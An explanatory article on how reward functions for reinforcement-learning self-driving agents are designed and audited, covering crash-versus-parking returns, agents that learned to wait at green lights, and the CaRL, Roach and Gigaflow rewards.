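After 10 million steps, or about 12 days of driving, the trained agent completed 7% of its trips through traffic in the town where it was trained. On average, it hit a static object every 0.42 km and another car every 0.58 km. A network that Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained to imitate 14 hours of recorded driving completed 83%. The reward may not be the cause of the difference, because Dosovitskiy and colleagues say they lacked the resources to tune the learning algorithm's settings, and they tested no other reward.

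The agent hit pedestrians much less often, once in 17.8 km, and they suggest this may be because such collisions carry a large negative reward. The formula does not appear to include one. If the damage reading is in kg·m/s, accelerating a 75 kg pedestrian to the car's speed of 60 km/h subtracts 0.025, a twentieth of the penalty for hitting the wall. CARLA's pedestrians also try to avoid cars, which probably helped.

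Knox and colleagues could calculate the returns for only nine of their ten reward functions, because collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing a junction | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 |
| CARLA, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
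| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 |
| City driving, starting from imitation | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| City driving with a motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 |
| City driving with a rule-based target speed | 599 | 25 | 1,200 |
| Motorway lane choice | 674 | 0 | 1,358 |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 |

(For the crowd, the article prints a crash return of −515.71. The reward formula gives −2,342, and the article's later results also need that figure.)

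The racing game hardly counts, as Knox and colleagues say, because nobody gets hurt in it. The others show that the size of a penalty means little unless it is compared with the other rewards. The system that starts from imitation subtracts 100 for hitting a car or a person, but it also adds the car's speed in km/h ten times a second, so at 60 km/h two steps of driving make up for the collision. The roundabout system subtracts 10 and adds about 5 per step, so the car also makes up for the penalty in about a fifth of a second.

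### The crash rate at which driving breaks even

Two reward functions passed, the one for the junction and the one for the crowd. Under both, parking scores higher than a crash that is sure to happen. Drivers face a risk of crashing, not a certainty, so the third check measures how much crash risk is acceptable under a reward function.

The method comes from utility theory. If a crash is worse than staying parked, and staying parked is worse than arriving, there must be some success rate p at which setting off is exactly as good as staying put. Writing G for the return of each outcome,

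G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

Knox and colleagues illustrate this with returns of −5 for parking, 10 for success and −10 for a crash. Driving and parking have equal expected returns when −5 = 10p − 10(1 − p), where p is the probability of success, so p = 0.25. At that rate the car completes a third of a trip per crash, plus the half trip it drives before crashing. On a 1 km route, that makes 0.33 + 0.5 = 0.83 km per collision. Driving has a higher expected return than parking only if the car averages more than this distance between crashes.

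The junction reward is simple enough to make a good worked example. It subtracts 0.01 at every 0.2-second step, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that the crossing is 20 m long and takes four seconds, and that a parked car stays put until the 20-second time limit.

- Getting across takes 20 steps: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- Crashing halfway takes 10 steps: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1.
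- Staying parked takes 100 steps: −1.

A car that completes a fraction p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835 of its crossings and crashes on the rest scores as well as a car that never sets off. That is about five successful crossings per crash, or 0.11 km per collision.

The same paper also has a version of the task in which an obstruction hides the cross traffic and the time limit is 60 seconds. Waiting that long returns −3. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even crash rate doubles to one attempt in three, even though the view is worse.

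The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, at 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compared this with an estimate for drunk teenagers. They took US figures for police-reported collisions among drivers aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most, and multiplied the risk by 37 to allow for drunkenness. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as these drunk teenagers would score higher by driving than by parking. This implies roughly 2,000 km per collision for the drunk teenagers and about 75,000 km for sober drivers of the same age.

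These numbers are rough because police reports leave out many small bumps that a simulator would record, and because the result for each reward depends on an assumed route length. But such errors might change the result by a factor of ten, not 2,000. To match even the drunk teenager, the junction reward would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

### Loopholes and the other checks

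The fourth check starts from a trained policy. If the car keeps doing something odd, the designer takes one drive where this happens, edits it as little as possible to remove the odd behaviour, and compares the returns of the two versions. If the odd version scores higher, the reward has a loophole. Knox and colleagues prefer "loophole" to "reward hacking", which they think unfairly blames an agent for correctly optimising a flawed formula.

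They found no disastrous loopholes in the driving papers. They suspect that the teams had already seen any bad ones in training and adjusted the reward until they went away. The only example they give is the racing car that stuck to the middle of the track.

Every term in the CARLA reward formula measures a change since the previous step, so the car loses 2 points when it drives onto the pavement and gets them back when it drives off. Without discounting, a car could pass a traffic jam by driving 100 m along the pavement with no net penalty. With γ = 0.99, ten seconds on the pavement would lose it about 1.3 points, roughly the reward for little more than a metre of progress. The same cancelling makes potential-based shaping safe, but here it removes a penalty that the designers presumably wanted to keep. The trained agent drove onto the pavement every 0.75 km, but it also kept running into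 static objects, so this may just have been bad steering.

A fifth check is for things that matter but are missing from the reward. Knox and colleagues list eight that a driving reward might need, including passenger experience and obeying the law, and judge that all ten rewards lacked at least one. They admit that this judgment is subjective. For example, a penalty for acceleration covers some of what passengers feel, but not their fright when a driver brakes safely but late. In the preprint, they treated missing items only as a warning sign, but in the journal version they count them as a flaw.

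The last three checks are still only warnings. One is for double counting, as when a reward subtracts points for a collision and again for the repair bill. Another is for details missing from the published paper, since only one of the ten papers gave the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a step. These details can matter as much as the weights, as the junction's two time limits show.

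The remaining warning is about tuning by trial and error. Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had arrived at their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, changed the weights or terms, and repeated the process until it drove acceptably. The final weights suit one algorithm and one length of training. Designers then often train for longer with the chosen reward, which gives the agent time to find behaviour they never saw while tuning. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the reward suits the one the team tuned it on.

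Knox and colleagues accept two uses of trial and error. A designer may tune shaping that is separate from the real objective, or correct the objective after a trained car's behaviour shows that they misunderstood the task. Knox and colleagues knew of no research on how trial and error affects the results, though there have been experiments since.

### The beginner who stays parked

An obvious objection is that with a realistic penalty, a new agent might just learn to stay parked, much as the simulated arm stopped reaching for its button when Braun and colleagues raised the collision penalty. On this view, designers use a lenient reward to get the agent moving, not to set an acceptable number of crashes.

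Knox and colleagues reply that the objection gives no reason to keep the penalty low, because an agent can start from a policy that already drives fairly well, or the designer can add shaping openly. They also point out that the right level of leniency depends on how well the agent currently drives. Under the junction reward, for example, an agent that gets across k times for every crash earns more reward by setting off than by staying parked as long as the collision penalty is below 1.8k + 0.9.

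| Crashes | Highest penalty at which driving still pays |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 attempts | 2.7 |
| 1 in 100 | 179 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 18,000 |

The published penalty of 10 is too high for a beginner that crashes half the time and far too low for an agent that crashes once in a hundred attempts. Knox and colleagues suggest setting the crash penalty in the real objective to a value that people would accept on the road, then training with a smaller penalty and raising it to that value as the agent improves. The smaller penalty is then a temporary form of reward shaping.

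This seems right in principle, but they left testing it to future work. One difficulty is that the agent has to crash now and then to learn from the penalty. At one crash in 100,000 crossings of four seconds each, it would drive for more than four and a half days between crashes. A single update would then contain a penalty of 180,000, while an ordinary crossing returns 0.8. Raising the penalty too soon could also make the agent go back to staying parked.

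### A price for every outcome

Designers often tune reward weights by trial and error, partly because a minute's delay, a litre of fuel and a broken leg have no obvious common unit. Knox and colleagues suggest measuring them all in money. The return of a drive would then be the expected change in net profit, added up over everybody it affects, and nobody would have to choose weights.

Governments already put a monetary value on preventing a death. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. At that rate, a one-in-ten-million chance of a death on a trip subtracts $1.16 from the reward.

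An invented example shows how this could change the break-even crash rate. Suppose a 10 km trip is worth $20 to the people involved, staying parked is worth nothing and the average collision does $100,000 of harm. Driving then breaks even at about one collision per 5,000 trips, or 50,000 km. That crash rate is still a little worse than a sober teenager's, but it is hundreds of thousands of times stricter than the junction reward's and requires no tuning.

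It is hard to decide how much each outcome is worth. Knox and colleagues try to define just three terms and run into trouble with each. Even progress, which looks like the simplest, is hard to define. If it is the share of the route covered, a taxi that always drops its passengers halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, though most people would much prefer the second. The value of a partial trip also depends on whether the passenger is going out for urgent medicine or a snack, which the car is unlikely to know.

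Breaking the law can lead to fines, lost time or prison, which are hard to convert into one another, and it also has costs for courts and police. The designer would also need the traffic laws of every region in a form a program can use. The designer might measure passenger experience with ratings after each ride, but people describe their own feelings unreliably and would tire of answering. Knox and colleagues wonder whether repeat use of the service would be a better measure.

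Adding up everyone's profit has another problem, which they do not discuss. Enough small gains for passengers can outweigh an injury to a pedestrian who gained nothing from the trip. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs to limit harm as well as penalize it.

### Driving rewards since the audit

Abouelazm and colleagues found many of the same habits in their 2024 review of driving rewards. Most of the papers they covered added the terms together, often with no weights to put safety ahead of progress. Others set the weights by hand. Many left out comfort altogether, and none adapted the reward to the driving context, such as the weather or the type of road. The review covers at least five of the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues had studied closely, including the one from CARLA, so it does not independently confirm their findings.

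Abouelazm and colleagues also looked for methods of validating a reward function and found only the set of eight checks. They doubt that a person can apply all eight to something as complicated as driving, and would like software to search for dangerous scenarios. They did not calculate returns for the newer rewards, and nobody seems to have repeated the crash-or-parked count on papers published since the audit.

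As an alternative to hand-set weights, the review recommends Rulebooks, a method that ranks rules by priority. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, built a reward on this idea. An episode ends when the car arrives, leaves the road or hits something, and only that event counts in the last step:

- Arriving gives +50, or +25 if the car is too far from the middle of the lane.
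- Leaving the road gives −50.
- A collision gives −50 × (0.5 + 0.5 × v/6), where v is the speed in metres per second and 6 is the maximum. This runs from −25 at a standstill to −50 at full speed.

At every other step,

reward = progress − risk − 0.25 × style − 0.0625 × discomfort − 1 if the car breaks a traffic rule

Progress is the distance the car covers in one step as a fraction of the maximum possible. Style measures deviation from a target speed of 4 m/s and from the lane centre, and discomfort measures acceleration, jerk and sharp steering. Each level in the ranking gets a quarter of the weight of the level above. Because the levels are added together, enough progress can outweigh any amount of risk, which a strict ranking would forbid. Abouelazm and colleagues chose a weighted sum because an agent that puts progress last may never move.

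The new part is the risk term, which is there to penalise danger before anything touches. For most encounters its two halves both use this formula:

penalty = [((|dx| − cx) / rx)^Px + ((|dy| − cy) / ry)^Py + 1]^−4

Here dx and dy are the car's lengthwise and sideways distances to the other vehicle or obstacle, cx and cy are the distances at which they would touch, and rx and ry are the extra clearances the car should keep. The exponents Px and Py are either 2 or 4, depending on the kind of encounter. At the point of contact, the first two terms are zero and the penalty is 1. One full clearance further ahead, the penalty falls to 2⁻⁴, or about 0.06.

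One half of the risk term uses fixed clearances of 2 m lengthwise and 0.5 m sideways. The other half calculates clearances from a worst case, in which the car speeds up for 0.3 seconds before braking only gently. For an obstacle straight ahead, this gives a clearance of 9.7 m at 6 m/s and 4.1 m at 3 m/s. If the obstacle is 5 m away, slowing from 6 to 3 m/s cuts this penalty from 0.39 to 0.02. Slowing down doesn't reduce the progress reward, because it depends on distance and the route is the same length at any speed. For traffic crossing the car's path, the second half uses time to collision instead and applies a penalty below seven seconds.

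Much of this is shaping by the first check of Knox and colleagues, who gave keeping away from other vehicles as an example. Farama takes a similar view in the documentation for its simple driving simulator, highway-env. The simulator's rewards mostly combine speed with a collision penalty and leave out following distance, because an agent should learn to keep its distance anyway if the car in front might brake at any moment. Like the clearance term for the dead-end robot, the risk term belongs in the main reward if near misses are bad in themselves, but then somebody has to justify its size. Abouelazm and colleagues took their settings mainly from an existing safety model, not from evidence about how bad people think a near miss is.

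They tested the reward in CARLA at junctions without traffic lights. Three agents trained on seven junctions and then drove through three new ones. The first agent's reward covered little more than progress and obeying the rules, the second's also included the style and comfort terms, and the third's was the complete reward. The table compares the second and third agents by percentage of episodes. A traffic density of 1 is the maximum the scenario allows.

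| Traffic density | Collisions without risk term | Collisions with it | Off the road without it | Off the road with it | Arrivals without it | Arrivals with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 35.5 | 19.6 | 0.2 | 7.3 | 64.0 | 73.1 |
| 0.75 | 53.9 | 30.5 | 0.1 | 8.9 | 45.5 | 60.6 |
| 1.0 | 62.7 | 38.8 | 0.0 | 12.8 | 36.3 | 48.4 |

Abouelazm and colleagues report that collisions fell by an average of 21 percentage points, or about 42% in relative terms. But the agent also left the road much more often, which cancels nearly half of the gain. They call this a necessary trade-off in heavy traffic, but in a real city a car that leaves the road could hit people on the pavement. They compared only agents that used versions of their own reward, so the test does not show whether their elaborate formula works better than a simple penalty for short times to collision.

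Even in the lightest traffic, the best agent crashed on about one trip in five. Under the audit's simple junction reward, a car that crashes on more than one trip in six would score higher by staying parked.

The published formula is not enough to tell whether the 2025 reward would pass the crash-or-parked test, because Abouelazm and colleagues give neither the length of a step nor the length of the route. A car driving at the target speed of 4 m/s earns 0.67 per step and loses 41.7 if it crashes, while a parked car loses 0.125 per step for being below the target speed. With ten steps a second, the moving car makes up for a crash in 25 m, so a crash halfway along any route longer than 50 m would have a positive return, apart from whatever the risk term subtracts. With one step a second, it would need 250 m, and on a short route through a junction the parked car could easily have the higher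 return.

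## A simulated car that waited at green lights

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) at the University of Tübingen tried a reward with one main term, the distance covered along the route, instead of balancing several terms. They compared it in the CARLA simulator with the reward of Roach, an earlier and widely copied planner. Some cars trained on Roach's reward had learned to stand still at green lights.

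### What Roach earned

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, built Roach as a teacher whose driving other networks could imitate. It does not use cameras. It receives a map of its surroundings seen from above, drawn from the simulator's exact state, and chooses steering and acceleration ten times a second. Its reward at each step is:

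reward = 1 − |v − v*| / 6 − 0.5 × d − |ψ| − 0.1 if the steering changes by more than 0.01

Here v is the car's speed in metres per second, d is its distance in metres from the centre line of the planned route, and ψ is the angle in radians between its heading and the route's. Hand-written rules set the desired speed v* to 6 m/s (about 22 km/h) on a clear road and lower it steadily to zero as the car nears a vehicle, a pedestrian, a red light or a stop sign.

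The episode ends with a penalty of 1 + v if the car collides with something or runs a red light or stop sign. It ends with a penalty of 1 if the car strays more than 3.5 m from the route or stands still for more than 90 seconds. Otherwise the episode never ends, because the car gets a new destination whenever it reaches the current one.

This reward is very dense. A car travelling at 5 m/s on a clear road, 0.4 m off the centre line and 0.1 radians off the right heading, receives 0.83 − 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.53, and any small correction immediately raises the reward. Zhang and colleagues report that the speed term helped training a great deal.

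They also report that errors in the rules carried over to the driving. The rules counted cars in neighbouring motorway lanes as obstacles, so Roach braked for them. The obstacle detector covered a sector of only about 40 degrees, and after right turns Roach tended to hit things the detector had missed. Zhang and colleagues suggested replacing the detector or dropping the rules.

### Why standing still scored well

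The green-light problem comes from the speed term.

| Situation | Desired speed (m/s) | Actual speed (m/s) | Speed reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on a clear road | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Driving slowly on a clear road | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Waiting at a red light | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Waiting at a green light | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A car that waits at a red light earns as much reward as one that drives perfectly, and it cannot run into anything. If it keeps waiting when the light turns green, it earns nothing but is not penalized, and the full reward returns at the next red. Jaeger and colleagues note that lights in CARLA are often red for a long time and green only briefly.

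Suppose a light is red for 30 seconds and green for 10. A car that never moves earns 300 of the 400 points available in each cycle, while good driving would earn nearly all 400. Waiting is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the policy lower the score although a very different policy would do better. With the discount factor of 0.99 that both teams used, waiting from the moment the light turns green is worth about 35 points. A beginner that averages half a point per step and then crashes at 6 m/s would have to drive for about 14 seconds to match that.

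Because of discounting, the 90-second limit does almost nothing to discourage this. The limit is 900 steps away when the wait begins, so a penalty of 1 at the limit counts as about 0.0001, and even losing 100 points of later reward counts as only about 0.01.

Jaeger and colleagues show a policy that keeps the car standing at a green light after roughly 2 million steps of training. Many training runs got past this stage, but the finished policy still slowed the car down for green lights. In their example, the car drops from 4 to 3 m/s as it approaches the light and speeds up to 5 m/s once it is through. They suspect the car slows down because this improves its chance of catching the next red.

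Under the formula, even a competent driver can get more reward by waiting at a green light. If the car averages a reward of 0.8 per step while moving, stopping for a 30-second red brings more reward than driving on, and waiting at a green brings more whenever it has less than about two seconds left. The car cannot see how long the green will last, but approaching more slowly makes a red more likely.

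### One source of reward

Jaeger and colleagues replaced all this with:

r = RC × Πp − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in the step, so a whole route is worth 100. Πp is the product of several factors between 0 and 1, one for each kind of lesser fault. A factor is 1 if the car is not committing that fault. Major faults end the episode, and some also incur a penalty, T. T is 1 for a collision or running a red light, and 0 for leaving the road, ignoring a stop sign, straying more than 30 m from the route or standing still for 90 seconds.

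The factor for speeding falls from 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it. Suppose a car on a 1 km route speeds for a while and later crashes:

| Part of the drive | RC | Factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m without faults | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| 200 m at 4 km/h over the limit | 20 | 0.5 | 10 |
| 100 m without faults | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Crash | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Last 300 m, never driven | 0 | – | 0 |
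| Return | | | 59 |

A faultless drive earns 100 points. The car lost 10 points for speeding and 31 for crashing, 30 of which it could have earned on the rest of the road. The main penalty for crashing is therefore the end of the episode, and an earlier crash loses more points.

If the car had also drifted halfway from the lane centre to the lane marking while speeding, its factor would have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. But lesser faults can never push the reward for a step below zero, so bad driving still earns at least as much as standing still until something ends the episode. Roach adds its terms, so a beginner moving at 3 m/s and 1.2 m off the centre line earns 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, which is less than the 0 for standing still on the centre line and facing the right way.

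The other factors are 0 on the pavement or in an oncoming lane, 0.5 when a collision is predicted within one second, and as low as 0.5 for rough driving. A predicted collision or rough driving reduces the reward for the next 500 steps, or 50 seconds. At 30 km/h, one near miss halves the reward for about the next 400 m. Without discounting, the car would do best to park until the penalty expired, but with a discount factor of 0.99, a 50-second wait shrinks all later reward to less than 1% of its value, so the car does better to keep driving.

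### Three principles

Jaeger and colleagues give three principles for such a reward. The first is that the total must be finite. A route offers only 100 points, and the car can collect each one only once, by moving forward. Waiting at a light earns nothing, whatever its colour.

Second, the reward should depend on what the car achieves and leave open how it does so. This is close to the rule of thumb that Knox and colleagues took from textbooks. The new reward has no desired speed or rule-based planner, and the car may choose its own lane. However, the factor for distance from the lane centre is a rule about how to drive. Jaeger and colleagues included it because the car otherwise learned to drive but ignored the lanes.

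The third principle is that the best policy under the reward should also be the best under the metric used for testing. CARLA's usual metric, the driving score, is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. A complete drive without infractions gets 100 under both the reward and the driving score.

This guarantees only that the training reward and the driving score agree about perfect driving. For example, one car might collide once after 100 m and then finish its 1 km route, while another stops for good after 550 m without hitting anything. With a typical factor of 0.65 per infraction, their driving scores are 65 and 55. The training reward gives them 9 and 55, because the collision ends the training episode. The training reward's ranking seems better for safety, but the two measures do disagree, and no driver in these experiments came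 near perfection.

### Why the crash penalty is so small

An untrained agent in heavy traffic may crash after 30 m. On a 1 km route it earns 3 − 1 = 2, more than the 0 for staying parked, so training encourages it to keep driving. With T = 10 it would earn −7 and learn to stay parked. Jaeger and colleagues therefore keep T small enough that an untrained agent does not lose reward by setting off.

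As a result, the formula fails the crash-or-parked test of Knox and colleagues. A car that crashes halfway gets a return of 49, while one that stays parked gets 0. Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane at the halfway point, and the car can either wait behind it forever or squeeze past. Squeezing past has the higher expected return unless the chance of a crash is above 98%.

If a safe gap will come later, a car trained without discounting loses nothing by waiting for it, so it should never accept a risk to save time. But Jaeger and colleagues rely on the discount factor to discourage waiting, and this text's own arithmetic suggests that it does so far too strongly. At 30 km/h each step earns 0.083 points, so with γ = 0.99 all future driving is worth about 8.3 points. Waiting ten seconds reduces that to 37%, or 3.0 points. Going at once is worth 8.3 − 9.3q, where q is the probability of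 an immediate crash, so the car scores higher by going unless q is above 57%. To save one second, it should accept a risk of up to about 8.5%.

These figures are for a policy that exactly maximises the discounted return, and a trained network may take less risk. A larger T would lower them, and with T = 100 the acceptable risk for saving ten seconds falls to about 5%. The gradually rising penalty that Knox and colleagues proposed would suit this reward well, but Jaeger and colleagues used a fixed T.

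### What happened when the mini-batch grew

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy can change in one round of updates. For each update, PPO averages over a sample of recorded steps called a mini-batch. A larger mini-batch makes the update less noisy and makes it practical to spread the work over many simulators when training on a lot of data.

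Jaeger and colleagues trained policies with each reward at two mini-batch sizes and tested them on longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes of 1 to 2 km. Each route has 5 to 21 staged dangers, such as another car running a red light, and the surrounding traffic drives at up to 80 km/h. Every result is the average driving score of five training runs with different random seeds, each tested three times. The figure after ± is the standard deviation between runs.

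| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach's dense reward | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Simple reward | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the small mini-batch, the dense reward did better, which fits the common belief that agents in traffic need plenty of feedback. With the larger mini-batch, the dense reward failed almost completely. On many routes the car didn't drive at all, because a stationary car in the right place and pointing the right way isn't penalized for position or heading. By the end of training, the car had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer.

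Jaeger and colleagues hypothesize that noisy updates can knock a policy out of a local optimum, while smoother ones leave it there. Too few updates are another possible cause. The researchers enlarged the mini-batch by collecting four times as much driving before each round of updates. If the total stayed at 10 million steps, as it seems to have, the policy got only a quarter as many updates. With more, a policy that was just starting to accelerate might have kept learning.

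The best results of the two rewards, 34 and 38, are also too close to separate with five runs each. Changing one setting reversed their order, which shows that the choice of reward depends on the training method. The experiment covers only one dense reward, one algorithm and one simulator, so it does not show that simple rewards are better in general. Jaeger and colleagues point out that other algorithms, including the soft actor-critic used for the dead-end robot, might not learn well from the simple reward because it provides so little feedback.

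The amount of data also matters. Jaeger and colleagues widened the car's view so that it could see fast traffic earlier, which at first made the task harder. The simple reward then reached 31 ± 7 with 10 million steps and a mini-batch of 1,024, and 64 ± 2, averaged over three runs, with 300 million steps (nearly a year of driving) and a mini-batch of 16,384. The longer run took a week on one server with eight graphics processors. Jaeger and colleagues did not report a run of the dense reward on that scale, so it is unclear whether it would have caught up.

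### Scores and collisions

The policy from the largest run is also called CaRL. The table compares it with other planners on the same routes. The article gives no unit for collisions, but the usual unit in CARLA is collisions per kilometre.

| Planner | Method | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Collisions with pedestrians | Collisions with vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | hand-written rules | 73 | 100 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
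| CaRL | simple reward | 64 | 82 | 0.01 | 0.36 |
| PlanT | imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96 | 0.07 | 0.43 |
| Roach | dense reward | 22 | 77 | 0.45 | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | dense reward, learned simulator | 7 | 39 | 0.97 | 2.55 |

CaRL hit far fewer cars and people than the other two planners trained by reinforcement learning, but this difference cannot be attributed to the reward alone. Roach had one thirtieth as much training data as CaRL, a narrower view and its original training settings, and its reward discouraged driving faster than 22 km/h. Think2Drive's code is not public, so Jaeger and colleagues had to rebuild the planner from its description.

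The rule-based planner still scored highest and had half as many collisions with vehicles as CaRL. However, it receives the type and settings of each staged danger, which no real car would have, and it has special rules for some of them. It also drove more slowly, averaging 12.5 km/h against CaRL's 16.4 km/h.

CaRL's most common failures were missing motorway exits and being hit from behind by cars that ran red lights. CARLA counts those collisions as CaRL's fault. If the unit is kilometres, CaRL collided with a vehicle about every 2.8 km. The routes are far more dangerous than ordinary streets, so this rate is a poor guide to how often it would crash in normal traffic.

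### A second simulator and a bonus for surviving

Jaeger and colleagues also trained the planner in nuPlan, a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Every nuPlan scene lasts 15 seconds, even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished could earn no more reward, so crashing after that would not reduce its total. The trained policies drove aggressively to make quick progress and took less care to avoid collisions.

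The fix was a bonus of 0.4 points for every step the car survives, with the route reward cut to 40% to keep the maximum at 100. This happens to change the result of the crash-or-parked test. A parked car now gets 60 points, more than the roughly 50 for a car that crashes halfway through both the route and the scene. Driving has the higher expected return only if the car succeeds more than about 21% of the time, which is still a very lenient threshold. The car could still learn to drive, probably because nuPlan starts it already moving, at the speed of the recorded human driver.

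CaRL scored 91.3 on nuPlan's own metric when other road users replayed their recorded movements and 90.6 when other vehicles reacted to it. The best rule-based planner scored 92.8 and 92.1. Jaeger and colleagues then trained a version that added terms for comfort, speed and time to collision to the route reward, in the same proportions as nuPlan's metric. With twice the training data, this version scored 93.9 and 93.1. The additive reward worked well in nuPlan, but early trials of it in CARLA, where cars start from rest, gave worse results because the policy got stuck not driving.

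### Work since then

Other designers keep the additive form and subtract points for standing still. *SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, gives 2 points per metre of progress and subtracts 0.05 at each step below 1 m/s, so that the policy does not learn to stop and wait. *CORAL* (2026) combines an idle penalty with rewards for stopping correctly at red lights and moving off again at green. Good drivers also stand still, but the *SceneFactory* penalty depends only on speed, so a car that waits to let another pass loses the same points as one that waits for no reason.

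Shi, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, applied CaRL's reward to a car that drives by camera. Their network first learned from recordings of expert driving, which gave it a score of 18 on longest6 v2. Reinforcement learning then raised this to 40, but only on a large scale:

| Training steps | Mini-batch | Driving score | Routes completed without a serious fault (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 256 | 12.7 | 0 |
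| 40 million | 1,024 | 25.3 | 13.9 |
| 100 million | 4,096 | 39.9 | 25.0 |

With the smallest mini-batch, the car drove worse than before the extra training. This agrees with the earlier finding that the simple reward needs large mini-batches. But Shi and colleagues increased the mini-batch and the amount of driving together, so we can't tell the effects of the two apart. They also did not try a dense reward.

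Roach's reward is also still in use. *PlanRL* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) kept the formula and Roach's training settings, including a mini-batch of 256, but had the network choose a short path instead of direct steering commands. On an older, less demanding CARLA benchmark, its planner scored 80 and Roach scored 75.

They also tested the published CaRL network there, and it scored only 58. It hit other vehicles about as often as Roach did, 0.27 times per kilometre against 0.31, but it got stuck 1.44 times per kilometre against Roach's 0.12. Lim and colleagues caution that the comparison is not entirely fair, because CaRL had learned to drive a different car in a different version of the simulator. CaRL may have got stuck because of that mismatch rather than its reward, and finding out would require retraining both planners under the same conditions.

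## Drivers trained against copies of themselves

CaRL learned to drive among cars that followed fixed rules. In self-play, the policy in training also controls the other road users, so the traffic becomes more skilful as the policy does. Programs have mastered chess and Go through self-play, and a team at Apple applied it to driving on a very large scale. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes Gigaflow, a simulator in which one neural network controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian.

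Training covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving. It took less than ten days on one server with eight graphics processors and used no recordings of human drivers. Each simulated world is a distorted copy of one of eight small maps and holds up to 150 agents. Each agent has to reach a destination, often after passing through up to three waypoints. It receives the exact positions, sizes and speeds of the nearest road users, so it does not need cameras.

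The drivers learned these skills slowly. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million training steps, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions but could not merge across several lanes. After 100 billion, every car got through.

### Ten terms

The reward at each step is the sum of ten terms. Seven of them have a weight w that differs from agent to agent.

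| Term | Reward (speeds in m/s) | Range of w |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | +1 for each waypoint or destination reached | – |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Stop line | −w for crossing it on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | −w for each limit on acceleration or jerk exceeded in a step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Lane direction | up to −w per second for facing against traffic, more if moving | 0.00025 to 0.025 |
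| Lane centre | roughly −w per second for each metre off the preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Reversing | −w per second | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Forward speed | up to +0.0025 per second above 2.5 m/s | – |
| Time | −0.000025 per second, unless stationary | – |

Goals and accidents affect the reward far more than the other terms do. A car would have to drive for 400 seconds to earn as much from the speed term as from one goal, but an episode lasts at most 360 seconds. By the standard of Knox and colleagues, the speed and lane terms are reward shaping. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the speed term sped up early learning and helped the cars avoid gridlock.

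The collision penalty ignores fault, so even a stationary car loses w if another car rams it. This encourages defensive driving, because a car does better if it also avoids accidents that others would have caused. To provide practice, the simulator occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles and has up to 10% brake sharply at random. The algorithm learns only from how the other agents cope, not from the actions of these disrupted agents.

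### One network, many drivers

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws new weights for every agent. It uses them to calculate that agent's reward and passes them to the network as inputs, alongside the car's speed and surroundings. The network therefore learns to drive differently for different weights. It does not receive other agents' weights, so it cannot identify the reckless ones in advance.

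Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s can avoid a crash only by braking as hard as possible. By our estimate, it loses about 0.9 points during the stop if its comfort weight is 0.1. A crash would subtract 1.0 point with a collision weight of 0, so the car gains almost nothing by braking. Raising the collision weight to 3 increases the crash penalty to 4.0 points, which makes braking clearly better.

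After training, the designer can choose a driving style by setting these inputs. For their main safety test, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set the collision and off-road weights to 3 and the stop-line weight to 1, the top of each range. A designer can try a hundred settings on one network, whereas most of the teams in the audit by Knox and colleagues had to train a new agent whenever they changed a weight. But the settings have to stay within the ranges used in training, since nobody knows how the network would drive with a collision weight of 30.

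Some weights affect the driving much more than others. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tried 200 random combinations in scenes from real traffic and measured how well each setting explained the differences between the cars' paths. The preferred lane position explained the most, and the collision weight was not among the top six, perhaps because a skilled driver avoids collisions in ordinary scenes whatever the penalty.

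### A small penalty with a patient driver

The crash-or-parked test gives different answers for different drivers. Take a route with three waypoints and a destination, and a car that crashes at 10 m/s after the second waypoint. Without discounting or the small per-second terms, the returns are:

| Collision weight | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
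| 3 | −2 | 0 | 4 |

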